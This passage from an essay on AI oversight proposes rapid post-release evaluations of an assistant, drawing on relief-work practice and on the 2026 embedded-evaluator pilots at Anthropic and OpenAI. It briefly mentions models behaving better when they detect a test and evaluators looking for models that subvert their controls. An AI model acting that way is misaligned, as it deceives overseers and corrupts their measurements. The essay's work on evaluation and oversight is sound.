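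The last difference is that a model may behave better when it detects a test. This has no close counterpart in relief work. Camp staff may tidy up for visitors, but an evaluator's presence doesn't change how well the tents keep out rain. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gives this as one of three reasons why checking the final version shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that serious problems can arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

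The comparison uses real conversations partly because prompts written for a test are easier for the assistant to recognise. The team can also have the support workers rate the replies that the new version gave in the 500 conversations from after the update. If about 12% of those are harmful, as in the test with the memory on, there is little sign that the assistant behaved differently in the test. If 12% of the real replies were harmful but only 4% of the test replies were, the evaluators should trust the real replies and find out what the test had changed. They should not accept the assistant's own explanation for its replies.

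### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A year ago, an outsider with access to internal records would have been the hardest part of this design to imagine. In September 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like an employee's. In response, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions for the companies to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

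In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on OpenAI's premises reviewing how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings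 of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These evaluators have more access than most outsiders have had. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives them unreleased versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to the engineers. But the first assessments cover models in training and internal use, and none examines how a released assistant affects its users. The trials therefore show that a company can give outsiders this kind of access, but not yet that it will do so when customers are complaining.

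AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the work they will do, but argues that scoped access does not meet the pledge of access like an employee's.

Mowshowitz also quotes the conditions for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo Research's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this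 limits its conclusions.

The rule on conversations would seriously handicap the hypothetical evaluation. The company might not want to confirm a finding such as "Three testers told us that they had warned about the memory feature." The evaluators could use the testers' written notes instead, if there are any. The right to describe the limits is worth copying, and the outsider's page should list whatever the team asked to see and didn't get.

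Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one of OpenAI's principles for outside assessors is to allow time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. It is harder to defend when users are at risk and could protect themselves if they knew. The 30-day period in the design is a compromise, and the company should warn users at once if it has not restored the old version.

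Speed is the least tested part of this design. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive made the promise on 12 September, and the company announced the agreements 65 days later. Six weeks on site is also three times as long as the whole hypothetical evaluation. A company that starts negotiating access after complaints arrive will finish negotiating long after the evaluation should have ended, so it needs a standing contract, just as aid agencies need a roster.

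Ten days may still be enough for outside evaluators if they check the insiders' work instead of repeating it. OpenAI describes an earlier exercise in which outside assessors reviewed the company's methods and evidence because running the tests themselves was impractical. The assessors found gaps that mattered for the decision, which OpenAI says were addressed.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a useful distinction in its title. An outsider could spend ten days with every record in the company and produce nothing usable. The fixed questions, the comparison and the executive's deadline are meant to make that less likely.

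### Objections to the design

Cosgrave and colleagues list ten objections that managers raise to real-time evaluations and reply to each. One objection is that the agency already pays its managers to do this sort of analysis, and the reply is that managers are too busy with daily problems to take a broader view. A developer could similarly object that it already has software checking conversations all day, but the reply about busy managers doesn't apply to software.

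Automated monitoring is better than any visiting team at measuring known problems quickly, and a company with good monitoring needs fewer evaluations. But in the example the classifiers missed the problem. They also could not have revealed why the company launched the update, and they cannot assess whether distressed people should be talking to the assistant. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks among the field's open questions.

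The evaluations also take little staff time. If the triggers start four evaluations a year, the team spends 160 working days on them, less than one full-time employee works in a year. A more serious weakness is that some harm will never set off a trigger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes from a different kind of exercise, which examines whole companies and will, if METR follows its plan, be repeated at intervals whether or not anyone releases a model. A developer could likewise run one evaluation a year on a date fixed in advance, even if nothing seems wrong.

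Another objection is that a quick review may displace deeper study, as Krueger and Sagmeister feared in relief work. An AI company may be more tempted than an aid agency to let this happen, because after a ten-day evaluation it can tell journalists that an independent expert has looked into the matter. No one would know whether months of conversation with the assistant leave people lonelier, and the company would no longer be under pressure to find out.

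The hypothetical team puts in 40 working days, while six people from Apollo Research working for four months would put in about 500. The final report should therefore list the questions the team couldn't answer, and the executive should have to say for each one whether the company will pay for a longer study, give researchers the data, or do neither. The company also shouldn't call the evaluation independent, since three of the four evaluators are its employees. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and a two-year study may describe an assistant that nobody uses any more. That is a reason to begin the longer study early, with the sample the quick team has already collected.

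I expect most outsiders to object that an internal team can't challenge a launch that earns money, and they would be largely right. Insiders get their salaries and often shares from the company, and they will want to work with the product team again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but don't replace them, because internal teams know their systems deeply. That is a good reason to include insiders, but it doesn't make them more willing to challenge a launch.

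An outside reviewer can at least disagree with a developer in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review and did not use it to suppress this disagreement. But the review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, and no one had to withdraw a profitable product because of it.

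The design gives the evaluators a little more power than that. They can start work without the product team's permission, and the old version comes back if the executive doesn't answer. An executive who does answer can still reject every recommendation and keep the update running because, for example, it has brought in two million subscribers. The board committee would then have the comparison, the complaints and the outsider's page, and could overrule the executive. If the committee also decides to keep the update, the evaluators have no further recourse inside the company, and regulators and customers will have only the published findings to work with.
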